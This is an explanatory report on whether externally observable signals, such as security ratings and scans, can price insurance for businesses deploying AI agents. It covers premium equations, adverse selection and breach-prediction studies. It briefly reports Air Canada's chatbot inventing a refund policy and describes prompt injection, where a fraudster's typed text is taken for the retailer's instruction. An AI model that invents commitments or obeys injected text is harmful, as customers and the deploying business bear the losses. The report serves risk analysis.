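# Can outside-in observable signals price the risk of deploying AI agents?

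## How insurers price a risk, and what can be seen from outside

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by using tools, data and permissions. For example, a program that reads a customer's complaint, finds the order and issues a refund is an agent, while one that only drafts a reply for an employee to check is barely an agent. Businesses now run agents that issue refunds on live accounts. An agent's mistakes can cause losses, and businesses often look to insurers to cover losses of this kind.

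Commercial firms already scan companies over the internet, without asking them, and sell the results as security ratings, which insurers use to judge how likely a company is to suffer a breach. An outsider can also observe some things about a business and its AI agent, but it is an open question whether these are enough for an insurer to set a price or a regulator to set a rule.

Companies are deploying agents much faster than insurers are building a record of the losses. Li, in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, cites a Protiviti survey of 900 executives, in which more than 68% of organisations were expected to have agents in their core operations by 2026, and a PwC survey in which 79% of US companies were already adopting them. Executives probably overstate adoption at their own firms. No body of settled agent claims exists yet, so Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation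 Becomes Profitable*, had to test a pricing method on simulated customers and other stand-ins. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents is in older policies that neither include nor exclude it. Trout's employer sells cover for agents and so has a commercial interest in this gap, but others in the industry are also concerned. Snape (2026), in *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*, reports a warning from the broker Lockton that autonomous transactions could change how insurers select and price risks.

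### An agent that issues refunds

An online retailer, for example, might have a customer-service agent on its website. The agent reads what customers type, looks up their orders, and can refund up to $200 on its own. An employee has to approve larger refunds. A software company built the agent on a large model from an AI laboratory. The laboratory and the software company are developers, the companies that build the model or the agent. The retailer is the deployer, the business that uses the agent.

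The agent could fail in several ordinary ways. It might misread the returns policy and overpay thousands of customers by a few dollars each. A fraudster might type text that the agent mistakes for an instruction from the retailer, an attack called prompt injection. The agent might send one customer's address to another, or promise something the retailer never offered. Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honour it.

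In *Insurance of Agentic AI*, Zhu (2026) separates information risk, which comes from what a system writes, from action risk, which comes from what it does. The Air Canada case involved information risk. The refund agent carries both risks, and its authority to pay affects both how often losses happen and how large they are. If the retailer raises the limit to $2,000, each mistake can cost ten times as much, and if it also drops the employee's approval, more mistakes get through. Zhu therefore treats autonomy as a main rating variable, and notes that the same model may pose a modest risk as a supervised drafting tool and a much greater one inside a payment system.

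Trout and colleagues describe a rule of thumb among security engineers that an agent should have at most two of three powers: to process input from unvetted people, to see private data, and to communicate externally or make material changes. The refund agent has all three, which is ordinary for customer service, so the $200 limit and the employee's approval matter a great deal.

### What goes into a premium

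A shoemaker knows what a pair of shoes cost before selling it. An insurer sells a promise and learns the cost later, so it has to estimate. Werner and Modlin (2016), in *Basic Ratemaking*, a textbook for actuaries, give what they call the fundamental insurance equation:

premium = losses + claim-handling expenses + underwriting expenses + underwriting profit

The losses in the equation are expected losses, which an insurer calculates by multiplying claim frequency (how often insured parties claim) by claim severity (the average cost of a claim). In an example from Werner and Modlin, 7,500 claims produce $18.75 million of losses, so the severity is $2,500.

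Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 retailers each insure an AI agent that issues refunds for a year. Twenty file a claim, and the average claim costs the insurer $40,000. The claim frequency is 2%, so the expected loss is 0.02 × $40,000 = $800 per retailer. The insurer adds $100 for handling claims, $200 for commissions, administration and taxes, and $100 for profit, and charges a premium of $1,200. The loss ratio, which is claims paid divided by premiums earned, is 800 / 1,200, or 67%.

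The profit line has a job beyond rewarding the shareholders. Premiums may turn out too small, so an insurer must keep capital in reserve, and whoever supplies that capital expects a return on it. How much capital depends on how the losses arrive. If twenty retailers claim every year, the insurer pays out a steady $800,000. If nobody claims for nine years and then 200 retailers claim together in the tenth, the yearly average is still $800,000, but the insurer needs $8 million when the bad year comes. Xu and colleagues write this into their premium formula directly:

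P = (1 + θ) × E[L] + λ × CVaR₉₅(L)

E[L] is the expected loss, and θ is a percentage added to it. CVaR₉₅(L) is the average loss across the worst 5% of cases, and λ sets how much the insurer charges for those cases.

Trout and colleagues offer a schematic pricing formula for agents. It multiplies severity, probability and exposure, adjusts for the system's design, the sector, and accumulation risk (the risk that one cause produces losses for many insured parties at once), and divides the result by one minus the profit margin. Exposure, the quantity of risky activity, is the difficult term. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Statement of Principles Regarding Property and Casualty Insurance Ratemaking* (1988) calls for a unit of exposure that varies with the hazard and can be verified. For an agent, the natural unit is usage, such as the number of conversations it handles. An outsider cannot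 easily count those but can often find the retailer's revenue. Revenue is an unreliable substitute, because a retailer with large revenue may hardly use its agent.

The 2% claim frequency is also uncertain. If the true frequency is 2%, the number of claims from a pool of 1,000 retailers will vary by chance, falling between about 11 and 29 in 95% of years. An insurer with one year of records might therefore estimate the frequency at 1.1% or at 2.9%, with no way to tell which is closer. Actuaries usually supplement a thin record with data from similar risks, but for agents, deciding which risks are similar is a large part of the problem.

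### Why insurers sort their customers

A flat price of $1,200 doesn't reflect differences in risk among the 1,000 retailers. Suppose half of them run their agents carefully and claim at a rate of 1%, while the careless half claim at 3%. The base rate, here 2%, is the share of the whole population that suffers the event in a given period, before anyone considers a signal. The relative risk is the event rate in one group divided by the rate in a comparison group, here 3% / 1% = 3.

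A price depends on both the base rate and the relative risk. With a base rate of 2%, a careless retailer's expected loss is $800 higher than a careful one's. If every rate were a hundred times lower, the relative risk would still be 3, but the difference would be $8, which is hardly worth the cost of finding out which retailers are careless.

Suppose the retailers know which half they belong to and the insurer does not. The careful ones expect $400 of claims and face a premium of $1,200. Some will pay it for peace of mind, but if they all leave, the remaining retailers produce $1,200 of claims each. The loss ratio is then 100%, which leaves nothing for commissions, and the insurer has to raise the premium to $1,600. Real customers vary by more than two levels of risk, so each increase can push out the safest group left. This is adverse selection, the tendency of worse risks to buy more cover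 when the insurer cannot tell them apart. Nineteenth-century assessment societies, which sold life insurance at rates that ignored age, failed this way; the Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 12* (2005) cites them as a warning.

Insurers may struggle to tell well-controlled AI agents from poorly controlled ones. Trout and colleagues describe two voice agents that give financial advice and seem similar from outside, though one has robust output filters and proper human oversight and the other has neither. They also compare two surveys. In one, nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, while in the other only one business in five reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The comparison is rough because the surveys covered different populations and underwriters may have picked better-than-average clients,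 but it suggests that insurers know less about how their policyholders manage AI risk than they think.

The usual remedy is risk classification, in which the insurer groups customers by characteristics that correlate with expected cost and charges each group accordingly. If the insurer could observe a signal that perfectly separated careful retailers from careless ones, it would charge them $800 and $1,600, and the careful retailers would have little reason to leave. An imperfect signal helps less. If it puts 70% of each half in the right group, the two groups have claim rates of 1.6% and 2.4%, the relative risk falls from 3 to 1.5, and the premiums become $1,040 and $1,360. This is still better than a single price, although 150 careful retailers now pay more than they would under one.

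A signal that is useful for pricing a group can still be nearly useless for predicting whether a particular member will claim. Even with the perfect signal, 485 of the 500 careless retailers get through the year without a claim.

In a simulated portfolio built by Xu and colleagues, a flat price made customers with little at stake overpay by $17,000 to $20,000 per agent task, while financial firms received an implicit subsidy of up to $55,000. These amounts depend on the loss sizes the researchers assumed, so the direction of the subsidy is more believable than its size. Xu and colleagues also prove that information about the customer and the agent's behaviour improves on pricing by product alone exactly when users of the same product have different expected claims.

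Under the Actuarial Standards Board's standard, a pricing characteristic has to correlate with expected cost, but it need not cause the losses. It should also rest on facts that people can readily verify and cannot easily manipulate. An unpatched web server could therefore, in principle, help price the risk of a retailer's refund agent, even though the server issues no refunds, because a retailer that neglects its server may also neglect its agent. That link would need to be tested with data.

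Moral hazard is a different trouble, and it starts after the sale. It is the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. The retailer buys its policy, notices that the employee who approves large refunds costs more than the premium, and raises the agent's limit to $2,000. Insurers push back by leaving the customer a stake. With a deductible D and a policy limit C, the insurer's payment on a loss of size S is

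min(max(S − D, 0), C)

so on a $50,000 loss with a $10,000 deductible the insurer pays $40,000, provided the limit is at least that high, and the retailer pays the rest. An observable signal can help here as well, if it shows the change in care while the policy is running and the insurer keeps looking. A scan on the day of sale would miss the new limit entirely.

### What the insurer can see, and what it does with it

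An outside-in signal is anything about an organisation or agent that a third party can observe without its cooperation. For example, anyone can visit the retailer's site, see that an agent answers the chat, and note how it responds to an ordinary question about returns. Inside evidence is information that only the organisation can provide or give access to, such as questionnaires, logs, permissions and audits. It includes the $200 limit and the record of how often employees reject the agent's proposed refunds.

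Most of what Trout and colleagues would have an underwriter ask about is information held inside the company. An outsider can usually tell whether an agent faces customers, but access settings, test results, incident logs and human oversight arrangements are much harder to see. Because these distinguish careful retailers from careless ones, insurers have reason not to rely on outside signals alone. But inside evidence is also flawed. Applicants often answer questionnaires wrongly, through misunderstanding or on purpose, and the answers on an annual form go out of date. A small retailer's premium will not cover the cost of an audit. In cyber insurance, automated outside-in scans take minutes, which has let insurers write more cover for small and medium-sized firms, while large clients with complicated risks still get a closer examination.

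An insurer can put a signal to three uses, and they need different evidence.

An insurer can use what it observes from outside to decide whom to insure. An underwriter might turn away any retailer whose agent offers a test shopper a refund that the published policy forbids.

Insurers can adjust premiums based on how well a customer manages risk. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for strong security. Nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports. These adjustments rely heavily on evidence from inside the insured company, and nobody has yet shown how large a discount an outside-in signal about an AI agent would justify.

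An insurer can also set a condition of cover, which is something the insured must do or maintain for the policy to pay or for the insurer to offer it. For the refund agent, the obvious condition is that an employee approves every refund above $200. Xu and colleagues distinguish sharply between such conditions and pricing, because a premium only moves a loss from one party to another, whereas a control such as human review can prevent the loss. The insurer must also be able to check that the condition is met, and here the proof is in the retailer's own approval logs.

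## How security ratings are built and tested against reported breaches

For more than a decade, researchers in ordinary cybersecurity have compared security ratings, and the outside-in signals behind them, with the breaches that companies reported. Their results give some idea of how much an outsider can learn from a scan, though nobody has years of such results for AI agents.

### From scan to score

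The rating firm Bitsight has published an outline of its method (Bitsight, 2026). To rate the online retailer with the refund agent, Bitsight would begin with a network map, which lists the internet addresses and domain names that belong to the retailer alone. An internet address, or IP address, is the number that other computers use to reach a machine. Five regional registries record which organisation holds which block of these numbers. Bitsight combines the registry records with the records that connect domain names to addresses, and adds its own private methods. Companies constantly buy, sell and move machines, so Bitsight must keep revising the map.

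Bitsight then contacts the machines on the map, as any visitor could, without trying to break in. It records which ports are open (a port is a numbered entrance through which a machine offers a service), which software responds and in what version, and whether the encryption works properly. It also watches for traffic from infected machines. If malware has added one of the retailer's computers to a botnet, a network of hijacked machines that a criminal controls remotely, that computer will regularly contact an address for instructions. Defenders can take over that address and record which machines contact it, a technique called sinkholing.

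Every observation counts towards one or more risk vectors, the graded components of the rating. Bitsight uses 26 of them, in three categories:

| Category | Weight | Examples of what it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Diligence | 70.5% | Open ports, encryption settings, outdated software, patching cadence, protection against forged email |
| Compromised systems | 27% | Botnet infections, machines that send spam or host malware |
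| User behaviour | 2.5% | Peer-to-peer file sharing |

Patching cadence is how quickly an organisation fixes publicly known flaws in its internet-facing software.

For each risk vector Bitsight computes a raw score, in the simplest cases a weighted count of the faults it has found. Older infections count for less. An open port stops counting once Bitsight confirms that the retailer has closed it, and otherwise stays on record for 60 days. Bitsight then corrects for size, because two infected machines in a firm of two people are a much worse sign than two in a firm of 100,000. It ranks the result against all the other organisations it rates, gives those in the top 10% an A, and adds up the vectors:

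raw rating = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₂₆r₂₆

Here r₁ to r₂₆ are the retailer's results on the 26 vectors, and w₁ to w₂₆ are the weights. Bitsight spreads the raw ratings over a scale from 250 to 900, of which it currently uses 300 to 820, and rounds down to the nearest ten. Finally, it deducts some points from organisations that have had a serious security incident.

Because of the ranking step, average ratings would stay the same if a new strain of malware doubled infections everywhere. Bitsight intends this, since the companies' own habits would not have changed, but an insurer's claims would still rise. A rating can therefore help an insurer sort 1,000 retailers from safer to riskier, but the insurer needs other information to set the overall level of premiums.

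The deduction for past incidents makes any test of the finished rating harder to interpret. Bitsight finds that companies with one incident tend to have more, so some of a rating's ability to predict breaches may come from breach history, which an underwriter can look up without scanning anything.

The weights are partly a matter of judgment, and they change. In an older presentation, Bitsight gave compromised systems 55% of the weight, diligence 35% and user behaviour 10%. A company with uncompromised machines but slow patching would probably have scored higher under the old formula. Rated companies can't easily work out such effects because vendors keep their scoring engines secret. *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings* (2026) proposes a machine-learning model that learns from the engine's past results to estimate how much a given repair would raise a company's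 score.

### Where errors enter

A rating firm that matches internet addresses to the wrong company will grade someone else's machines. Sarabi, Karir and Liu (2025), in *Scoring the Unscorables*, explain why the matching is difficult. No global directory shows who uses each address. The regional registries often record only the internet provider that received a block of addresses, not the small business that rents a few of them. Larger companies are not required to keep their entries current, and after a merger their machines may be listed under a subsidiary that few outsiders would recognise.

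Shared hosting makes this worse. Most organisations rent at least some of their machines from cloud providers, which often rotate addresses among customers. If the retailer's shop runs on a hosting platform, hundreds of other shops may share its address, and a scan that finds a fault there can't show which shop is responsible. Bitsight mostly limits its maps to assets that an organisation owns exclusively. This keeps other shops' faults out of the retailer's rating but leaves fewer assets to grade.

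This problem affects small firms most. The United States has more than 30 million small and medium-sized businesses, and Sarabi and colleagues note that a substantial share of them have no network of their own to scan. Small firms are also the customers insurers most want to scan cheaply.

Matching organisations by name also causes mistakes. *STRisk* (Hammouchi, Nejjari and colleagues, 2024) matched breached organisations to registry entries this way, and its software paired "white house" with "whitehouse hotel", an error a person had to catch. An insurer could avoid some of these mistakes by asking every applicant for its web address. Gallagher Re, a broker that arranges reinsurance (insurance for insurers), reports in *Can scanning technologies predict claims?* (2023) that the industry has stubbornly resisted doing so.

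IPv6, the newer kind of internet address, creates a different gap. A fast scanner can try all 4.3 billion or so addresses of the older kind, IPv4, in under an hour. At the same speed, it would need about 490,000 years to scan one standard IPv6 subnet, the sort of block that serves a single office network, because the subnet has 2⁶⁴ addresses. Rating firms therefore have to find IPv6 machines from clues such as domain-name records and traffic, and they will miss machines that leave no clues. If those are a company's least secure machines, the company will look more secure than it is.

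Bitsight studied how small errors in its maps affect ratings and found that most corrections leave the rating unchanged, while the rest are as likely to raise it as to lower it. Any organisation, customer or not, can also dispute a finding. This is less reassuring for a small firm that barely appears on a map than for one whose map is nearly right.

Even a perfect map covers only what is visible from outside. Bitsight says it generally can't see how a company's internal network is arranged or what other protections the company has in place. A rating would penalise the retailer for running an outdated server that looks dangerous from the internet, even if its engineers had cut that server off from everything valuable.

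### Disagreement between vendors

Gallagher Re compared how five vendors ranked companies in an insurance portfolio and found that the same company could rank near the safe end for one vendor and near the risky end for another. If the vendors were all measuring the same thing well, their rankings would be roughly the same. Gallagher Re charted only selected companies and gave no overall measure of agreement, so the typical gap may be smaller than the chart suggests. *External Scanning for Insurance*, an earlier presentation by the same team (Georgiou, Pocock and Poynter, 2022), called the scores inconsistent and attributed this to the vendors' different scoring methods.

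Differences in the vendors' maps and sensors probably also contribute to the disagreement. Some of it may be legitimate, because vendors build products for different purposes, and a score for a security team needn't suit an underwriter. But an insurer that licenses one vendor's overall score leaves a good deal to chance, because the retailer might pay a different premium under another vendor's score without having changed anything. Of the 34 insurers that Gallagher Re looked at, 13 used more than one vendor.

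Vendors can disagree about scores even when their observations are sound, because they may give the same observation, such as an open port, different weights. So it makes sense to ask whether the raw observations predict breaches, apart from the vendors' formulas.

### Forecasting breaches from raw signals

In 2015 Liu, Sarabi and colleagues, in *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, did exactly this, and later researchers still compare their results with theirs. They gathered 258 facts, or features, about each organisation's network without its help:

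- Five measured misconfiguration, for example the share of web servers with a security certificate that browsers do not trust.
- Another 180 were daily counts, over 60 days, of how many of the organisation's addresses appeared on public blacklists for spam, phishing and hostile scanning.
- A further 72 summarised those counts: how bad the bad spells were, how long they lasted and how often they came back.
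- One was the organisation's size, in internet addresses.

The study drew its outcomes from more than 1,000 incident reports in three public collections, covering mid-2013 to the end of 2014. It excluded thefts of equipment and deliberate misuse by insiders, which would be hard to predict from a scan. For comparison, it used organisations without a reported incident, chosen at random from a table of 2.9 million holders of internet addresses.

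They then trained a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that each learn from a random part of the data. The trees together produce a probability, and the researchers flag an organisation when its probability exceeds a chosen threshold. They trained the model on the earlier half of the incidents and tested it on the later half, using features from before each incident. Many machine learning studies split their data at random, which here would have let the model train on incidents that happened after the ones it was tested on.

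At one threshold, the forest flagged 90% of the organisations that went on to report an incident (the true positive rate) and 10% of the others (the false positive rate). At a stricter threshold, the figures were 88% and 4%. The results for the largest of the three collections held up when the forecast period increased from one month to as much as a year.

Untrusted certificates were the most important misconfiguration. But when the researchers trained a model on one group of features at a time, the misconfigurations performed worst and the 72 summaries performed best. The summaries reflect how quickly an organisation cleans up its infected machines and whether the infections return. Liu and colleagues suggest that people and procedures change slowly, which would make them good predictors. This supports the idea that an unpatched server can help price a risk even if it doesn't cause that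 risk.

Five of the best-known breaches of 2014 illustrate the model's performance. With the threshold at 0.85, it would have flagged four of them, including Home Depot, which scored exactly 0.85. It would have missed Target, which scored 0.84.

The study has several weaknesses, most of which Liu and colleagues discuss. Many of the incidents were attacks on websites. In the largest collection, 368 of roughly 700 relevant incidents concerned web applications. In another, 97 of 300 were defacements, in which an intruder replaces a page with their own message. A defacement is embarrassing but may cost an insurer very little. Having so many website attacks in the data may also explain why bad certificates, a website fault, predicted incidents so well.

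Public reports also miss most breaches, because a company usually reports one only when the law requires it or an outsider has noticed. Some companies counted as non-victims had therefore been breached and not reported it. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of this by relabelling some victims at random as non-victims, and the results did not change. But real underreporting is not random. A hospital that loses patient records often has to disclose it, while a retailer that pays a ransom may tell nobody, so a model trained on public reports partly predicts which companies have to report.

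Matching organizations to their networks was a problem here too. After an intruder defaced the website of the City of Mansfield, Ohio, the researchers traced the site's address to Linode, a cloud hosting company. They couldn't separate the city's machines from those of Linode's other customers, so they used Linode's whole network to represent Mansfield. They kept such cases because excluding them would have left too few incidents.

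The comparison group may matter most. The victims were organisations prominent enough to appear in a public collection, while the non-victims were drawn from address holders, many of them tiny, so the model's predictions probably relied partly on size.

### What a flag means when breaches are rare

A true positive rate of 90% does not mean that a flagged company has a 90% chance of an incident. Take 100,000 companies and a yearly incident rate of 2.35%, a figure from a different population than the one Liu and colleagues studied. Then 2,350 companies have an incident, and the model flags 90% of them, or 2,115. It also flags 10% of the other 97,650, or 9,765. Of the 11,880 flagged companies, only 2,115, or about 18%, have an incident. For any base rate p,

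share of flagged companies with an incident = 0.9p / (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p))

The right base rate depends on the population and on what counts as an incident. In the data of Liu and colleagues, victims made up far less than 1% of all organisations. Hu, Levi and colleagues (2022), in *Supply Chain Characteristics as Predictors of Cyber Risk*, found public breaches at between 1.00% and 1.55% of companies a year, and Georgiou and colleagues put the share of insured firms with a loss at around 5%. The same error rates give very different results across this range:

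| Yearly incident rate | Correct flags per 100,000 companies | False flags | Flagged companies that have an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | 9,990 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 900 | 9,900 | 8.3% |
| 2.35% | 2,115 | 9,765 | 17.8% |
| 5% | 4,500 | 9,500 | 32.1% |

Companies without an incident far outnumber those with one, so cutting the false positive rate helps more than catching the last few victims. If 2.35% of companies have an incident, the stricter threshold, which catches 88% of them and wrongly flags 4% of the rest, raises the share of flagged companies with an incident from 18% to 35%.

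The harm from false positives depends on what the insurer does with the flag. If it refuses to cover flagged companies, it turns away 11,880, of which 9,765 would have had no incident that year. Refusal also means that a company scoring 0.84 gets a policy and one scoring 0.85 gets none, though their scores are almost the same.

A premium only has to be right on average for the group. If every incident leads to a claim, and claims average $40,000 as in the earlier example, the expected loss is about $7,100 for a flagged company and $107 for an unflagged one, so the insurer can charge flagged companies more. It can also base each company's price on the estimated probability of an incident, so that a small error changes the price slightly but doesn't determine whether the company gets cover.

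These numbers are too good, however. If they were right, a flagged company would be 67 times as likely to have an incident as an unflagged one. Bitsight, which has a commercial incentive to report a large gap, says only that companies with low ratings are more than five times as likely to suffer a breach as those with high ratings, based on its records of more than 16,000 incidents. The two comparisons group companies differently, but that probably doesn't explain so large a difference. More likely, the 90% and 10% measure how well a model can distinguish organisations in the news from random holders of internet addresses. An insurer has to distinguish between applicants, which are much more alike.

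### Later tests

Hu and colleagues studied a problem closer to the insurer's. They used ratings from 2017 to 2019 for all 38,345 health care, oil and gas, and retail companies in Bitsight's database to predict public breaches in the following year. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen victim higher than a randomly chosen non-victim. Random guessing has an AUC of 50%, and a perfect model has an AUC of 100%.

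A model using only each company's sector and number of employees reached 76.5%. Adding Bitsight's scores raised this to 77.8%, and adding data on the company's digital suppliers and their suppliers raised it to 78.7%. These improvements are real but small, and an insurer already knows an applicant's size and sector. The extra data also made no visible difference among the companies the models ranked as riskiest, where an underwriter would most like help. Hu and colleagues concede that a long list of suppliers may simply indicate a complicated company.

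Another way to deal with differences between sectors is to study only one. *The relationship between cybersecurity ratings and the risk of hospital data breaches* (Choi and Johnson, 2021) used Bitsight's ratings of 594 hospitals and covered 2014 to 2019. Hospitals with low ratings were more likely to suffer a breach, as Healthcare IT News reported in *Hospitals lag other companies in cybersecurity risk ratings*. "Low" meant 400 or less, according to Burton's summary on Bitsight's own website, *Independent Study Finds Hospitals With Low Bitsight Ratings Have Greater Breach Risk*. That is close to the bottom of the scale, so the finding concerns hospitals with very poor ratings. American hospitals work under similar reporting rules, so unreported breaches distort this comparison less than most.

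Hammouchi and colleagues report the most impressive result in this literature, but it is also one of the least convincing. They studied about 3,800 American organisations and reached an AUC of 98% by combining scans with Twitter activity, such as how often people shared posts about a company. With technical signals alone, they reached 86%. Before training, they tried to correct for unreported breaches. Six models together identified 347 of the 3,016 non-victims as resembling victims, and the researchers relabelled them as victims. The method recovered 82% of the known victims whose labels they had deliberately flipped, which gave them some grounds for trusting it, but that check doesn't measure how many genuine non-victims it relabels by mistake. The final test included the new labels, so the final model's score partly reflects its agreement with similar models.

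Another problem is that Hammouchi and colleagues added up the signals over the whole period from 2016 to 2019, including the time after each breach, so some of the Twitter activity may have been a reaction to the breach. When they tested the model on a new set of victims using only signals from before each incident, it identified 43% of them with three months of data and 71% with six. These percentages match three and five out of seven, so the sample may have been very small. The new set also contained only victims, so the test could not measure how often the model raises false alarms.

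In the newest of these tests, Sarabi and colleagues tried to avoid the problem with network maps by ignoring internet addresses. Instead, they had software visit each organisation's website and record the technologies it used, such as a content management system or an advertising tracker. Almost every organisation has a website, so this works for small firms too, and the visits succeeded for more than 95% of the victims. Their model's AUC was 92.3% for general breach reports from 2022 and 2023 and 86.7% for a separate list of ransomware attacks. It did about as well on ransomware attacks from 2024, which the researchers had kept out of training.

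A model given only each organisation's sector, however, reached 90.7% on the general reports and 80.6% on ransomware. The general reports included many schools and universities, while the comparison websites were skewed towards information companies, so a model could do well just by recognising a school. Adding website technology raised the results to 94.9% and 89.5%, gains of about 4 points for general breaches and 9 for ransomware. These gains were larger than those Hu and colleagues got from Bitsight's scores, though the comparison was easier.

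Sarabi and colleagues visited the websites after the incidents, when victims might already have rebuilt them, so they avoid the word "forecast". When they repeated the tests with archived pages from before each incident, every result was worse, and the drop was largest for ransomware. They attribute this to gaps in the archive, which reduced the number of features from 1,013 to 590. Their explanation is plausible because the results fell by nearly as much when they limited the post-incident data to the same features.

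They also report that the model's probabilities need almost no adjustment, but this holds only for their own data, in which about 30% of the organisations were victims. In an insurer's portfolio, where perhaps one firm in twenty or one in a hundred has an incident in a year, the same probabilities would be far too high. The model's ranking of applicants might still hold, but the insurer would have to recalculate the price for each rank from its own records.

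The model's performance also depends on the kind of incident. When Sarabi and colleagues trained it on general breach reports and tested it on ransomware, the AUC fell to 79.3%. The two groups of victims came from different sectors and used different technologies. A model trained on publicly reported breaches would therefore be a poor choice for an insurer whose losses come mostly from ransomware.

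## What insurance claims show about security ratings

Insurance claims avoid some problems with public breach reports. Even a company that hides a ransom payment from the public must tell its insurer if it wants the money back. An insurer also knows which customers did not claim, so it has a comparison group. However, insurers and brokers keep these records private, so nearly all the evidence comes from companies that sell insurance, security ratings or both.

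Claims records leave out the companies that insurers refused to cover and most losses that fall below the deductible. They also include many claims that end without a payment, so a signal that predicts claims does not necessarily predict payments. In 2024, American insurers closed 28,555 cyber claims without a payment and 9,941 with one, according to the *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* by the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators.

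### Bitsight's ratings among Marsh McLennan's clients

In 2022 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan published *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents*, which compared Bitsight's security ratings with claims by the broker's clients. Bitsight supplied ratings for 365,000 organisations. Marsh McLennan matched these to clients that had bought cyber insurance through it, which left 12,000 organisations and almost 16,000 company-years (one company observed for one year). It counted an incident whenever a malicious attack between 2018 and 2021 led a client to notify its insurer or file a claim. There were roughly 375 incidents, a rate of 2.35% per company-year.

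The ratings dated from the start of each year, so they could not reflect an incident later in that year. A breach in 2018 could still have lowered a company's rating for 2019, because Bitsight deducts points for past incidents.

| Bitsight rating at the start of the year | Relative risk of an incident |
|---|---|
| 750 and above | 1.0 |
| 700 to 750 | 1.1 |
| 650 to 700 | 1.5 |
| 500 to 650 | 3.2 |
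| Below 500 | 4.8 |

Risk hardly changes with the rating above 700 but rises steeply as the rating falls below 650. The best band's incident rate must have been below the average of 2.35%, so the worst band's rate, which was 4.8 times as high, must have been below 4.8 × 2.35% = 11.3%.

Marsh McLennan doesn't give the number of incidents in each band, so it's hard to tell how precise the relative risk of 4.8 is. If the worst band contained 20 of the 375 incidents, for example, the true figure could be as low as about 3 or as high as about 7 from chance alone.

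Marsh McLennan ranked the signals using the rank-biserial correlation, which is the AUC on a different scale. A result of −1 means victims always scored worse than non-victims, 0 means the scores do no better than chance at telling the two groups apart, and −0.2 corresponds to an AUC of 60%.

In Marsh McLennan's analysis, thirteen Bitsight risk vectors and Bitsight's overall rating had a statistically significant correlation with incidents. The overall rating had only the fifth-strongest correlation, behind patching cadence, outdated desktop software, unwanted programs on company machines and outdated mobile software. According to Marsh McLennan, this is because Bitsight's formula gave these four signals too little weight. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024), a review of 18 studies, describes the overall rating as the strongest predictor, which contradicts Marsh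 McLennan's ranking.

Bitsight planned to use these results when it revised its formula. This is reasonable, but the revised formula needs to be tested on new claims, because a formula adjusted to fit one set of claims will look good on that set.

Within individual risk vectors, companies with a worse grade sometimes had fewer incidents than companies with a better one. Marsh McLennan attributed this to chance and often averaged neighbouring grades, such as D and F. For "unsolicited communications" (a company's machines trying to contact services they have no reason to contact), it published a single relative risk of 4.2 for all grades below A, so an insurer could not use it to charge a company with an F more than a company with a B. Despite the high relative risk, this vector ranked last of the thirteen, probably because few companies had a grade below A, which limits how well the vector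 can sort a portfolio by risk.

### How much of this is size

Marsh McLennan describes no adjustment for company size in the Bitsight study. This matters because of what it found in a similar study for a rival rating firm, which SecurityScorecard (2023) published as *Reduce cyber risk with the predictive power of security ratings*. That study covered about 12,000 organisations from 2019 to 2021, and it counted accidents and early warnings of a possible claim as well as attacks. The incident rate rose steeply with revenue:

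| Annual revenue | Companies | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|
| Under $100 million | 8,092 | 1.6% |
| $100 million to $500 million | 3,062 | 7% |
| $500 million to $1 billion | 559 | 9.3% |
| Over $1 billion | 955 | 9.9% |

The largest companies had incidents at about six times the rate of the smallest, a wider gap than the 4.8-fold difference between Bitsight's worst and best bands. If large companies also tend to have lower ratings, part of the difference between bands reflects size, which an insurer can learn by asking for a company's revenue. Bitsight's correction for size should reduce this problem, but comparing companies with similar revenue would have been more convincing.

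Seven of SecurityScorecard's measures predicted incidents, but its total score was not one of them. The strongest predictor was endpoint security, which covers the operating systems and browsers on a company's devices, followed by patching cadence. In both studies, some parts of a rating were better predictors than the total score, so an insurer that licenses only the total probably loses information.

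The SecurityScorecard study reports an overall incident rate of 3.1%, but its four revenue groups imply a rate of about 3.9%, and the study doesn't explain the difference. Among companies with revenue between $500 million and $1 billion, which had only about 50 incidents, no measure was distinguishable from statistical noise.

Patching cadence ranked second in this study. This supports the Bitsight result less strongly than an independent replication would, because both studies used the same broker's clients in overlapping years and probably counted many of the same incidents. Woods and Seymour nevertheless treat it as a replication.

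### What a scan adds to what insurers already know

For its 2023 study, Gallagher Re combined data on companies' technology (technographic data) with basic business facts such as revenue, industry and country (firmographic data). It selected policies from an 18-month period, took Bitsight's data as of the day each policy began, and looked for claims in the period that followed. It trained a model on 70% of the data and tested it on the other 30%, with no company in both parts. The main model used gradient boosting, which builds small decision trees one after another, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it.

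Revenue and industry predicted claims better than anything in the scans. Patching cadence was the strongest single scan signal, and it predicted claims much better when Gallagher Re scored a whole year of patching than when it used one day's result. A combination of three measures of website security predicted claims better still. Most of the 22 risk factors, including botnet infections, added nothing to the prediction.

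That seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues, whose best predictors came from histories of malicious activity, and with Marsh McLennan, which found that botnet infections correlate with claims. But a signal can correlate with claims and still add nothing to a prediction. Companies that patch slowly may also have more infected machines, in which case infection data adds little to a model that already includes patching records. An insurer that set separate surcharges for slow patching and infections would charge such a company twice for the same carelessness.

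Gallagher Re also sorted the policies into five equal groups by predicted risk. The worst group claimed much more often, but claim rates differed little among the other four. Marsh McLennan's bands follow the same pattern, though both studies relied on Bitsight's data. This evidence gives insurers good reason to charge more for a very poor rating, but much less reason to give a discount for an excellent one. The pattern was weaker for business email compromise, in which a criminal takes over or imitates a business email account. For these claims, the worst 60% of companies were at higher risk, perhaps because the attacks depend partly on human error.

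Gallagher Re's 2024 study, *Scanning the Horizon*, was larger, covering more than 62,000 companies in 67 countries and over 1,000 claims above a minimum size. When the model used only scan data, companies in the worst-scoring fifth were 3.17 times as likely to claim as those in the best. Adding firmographic data raised that ratio to 6.93.

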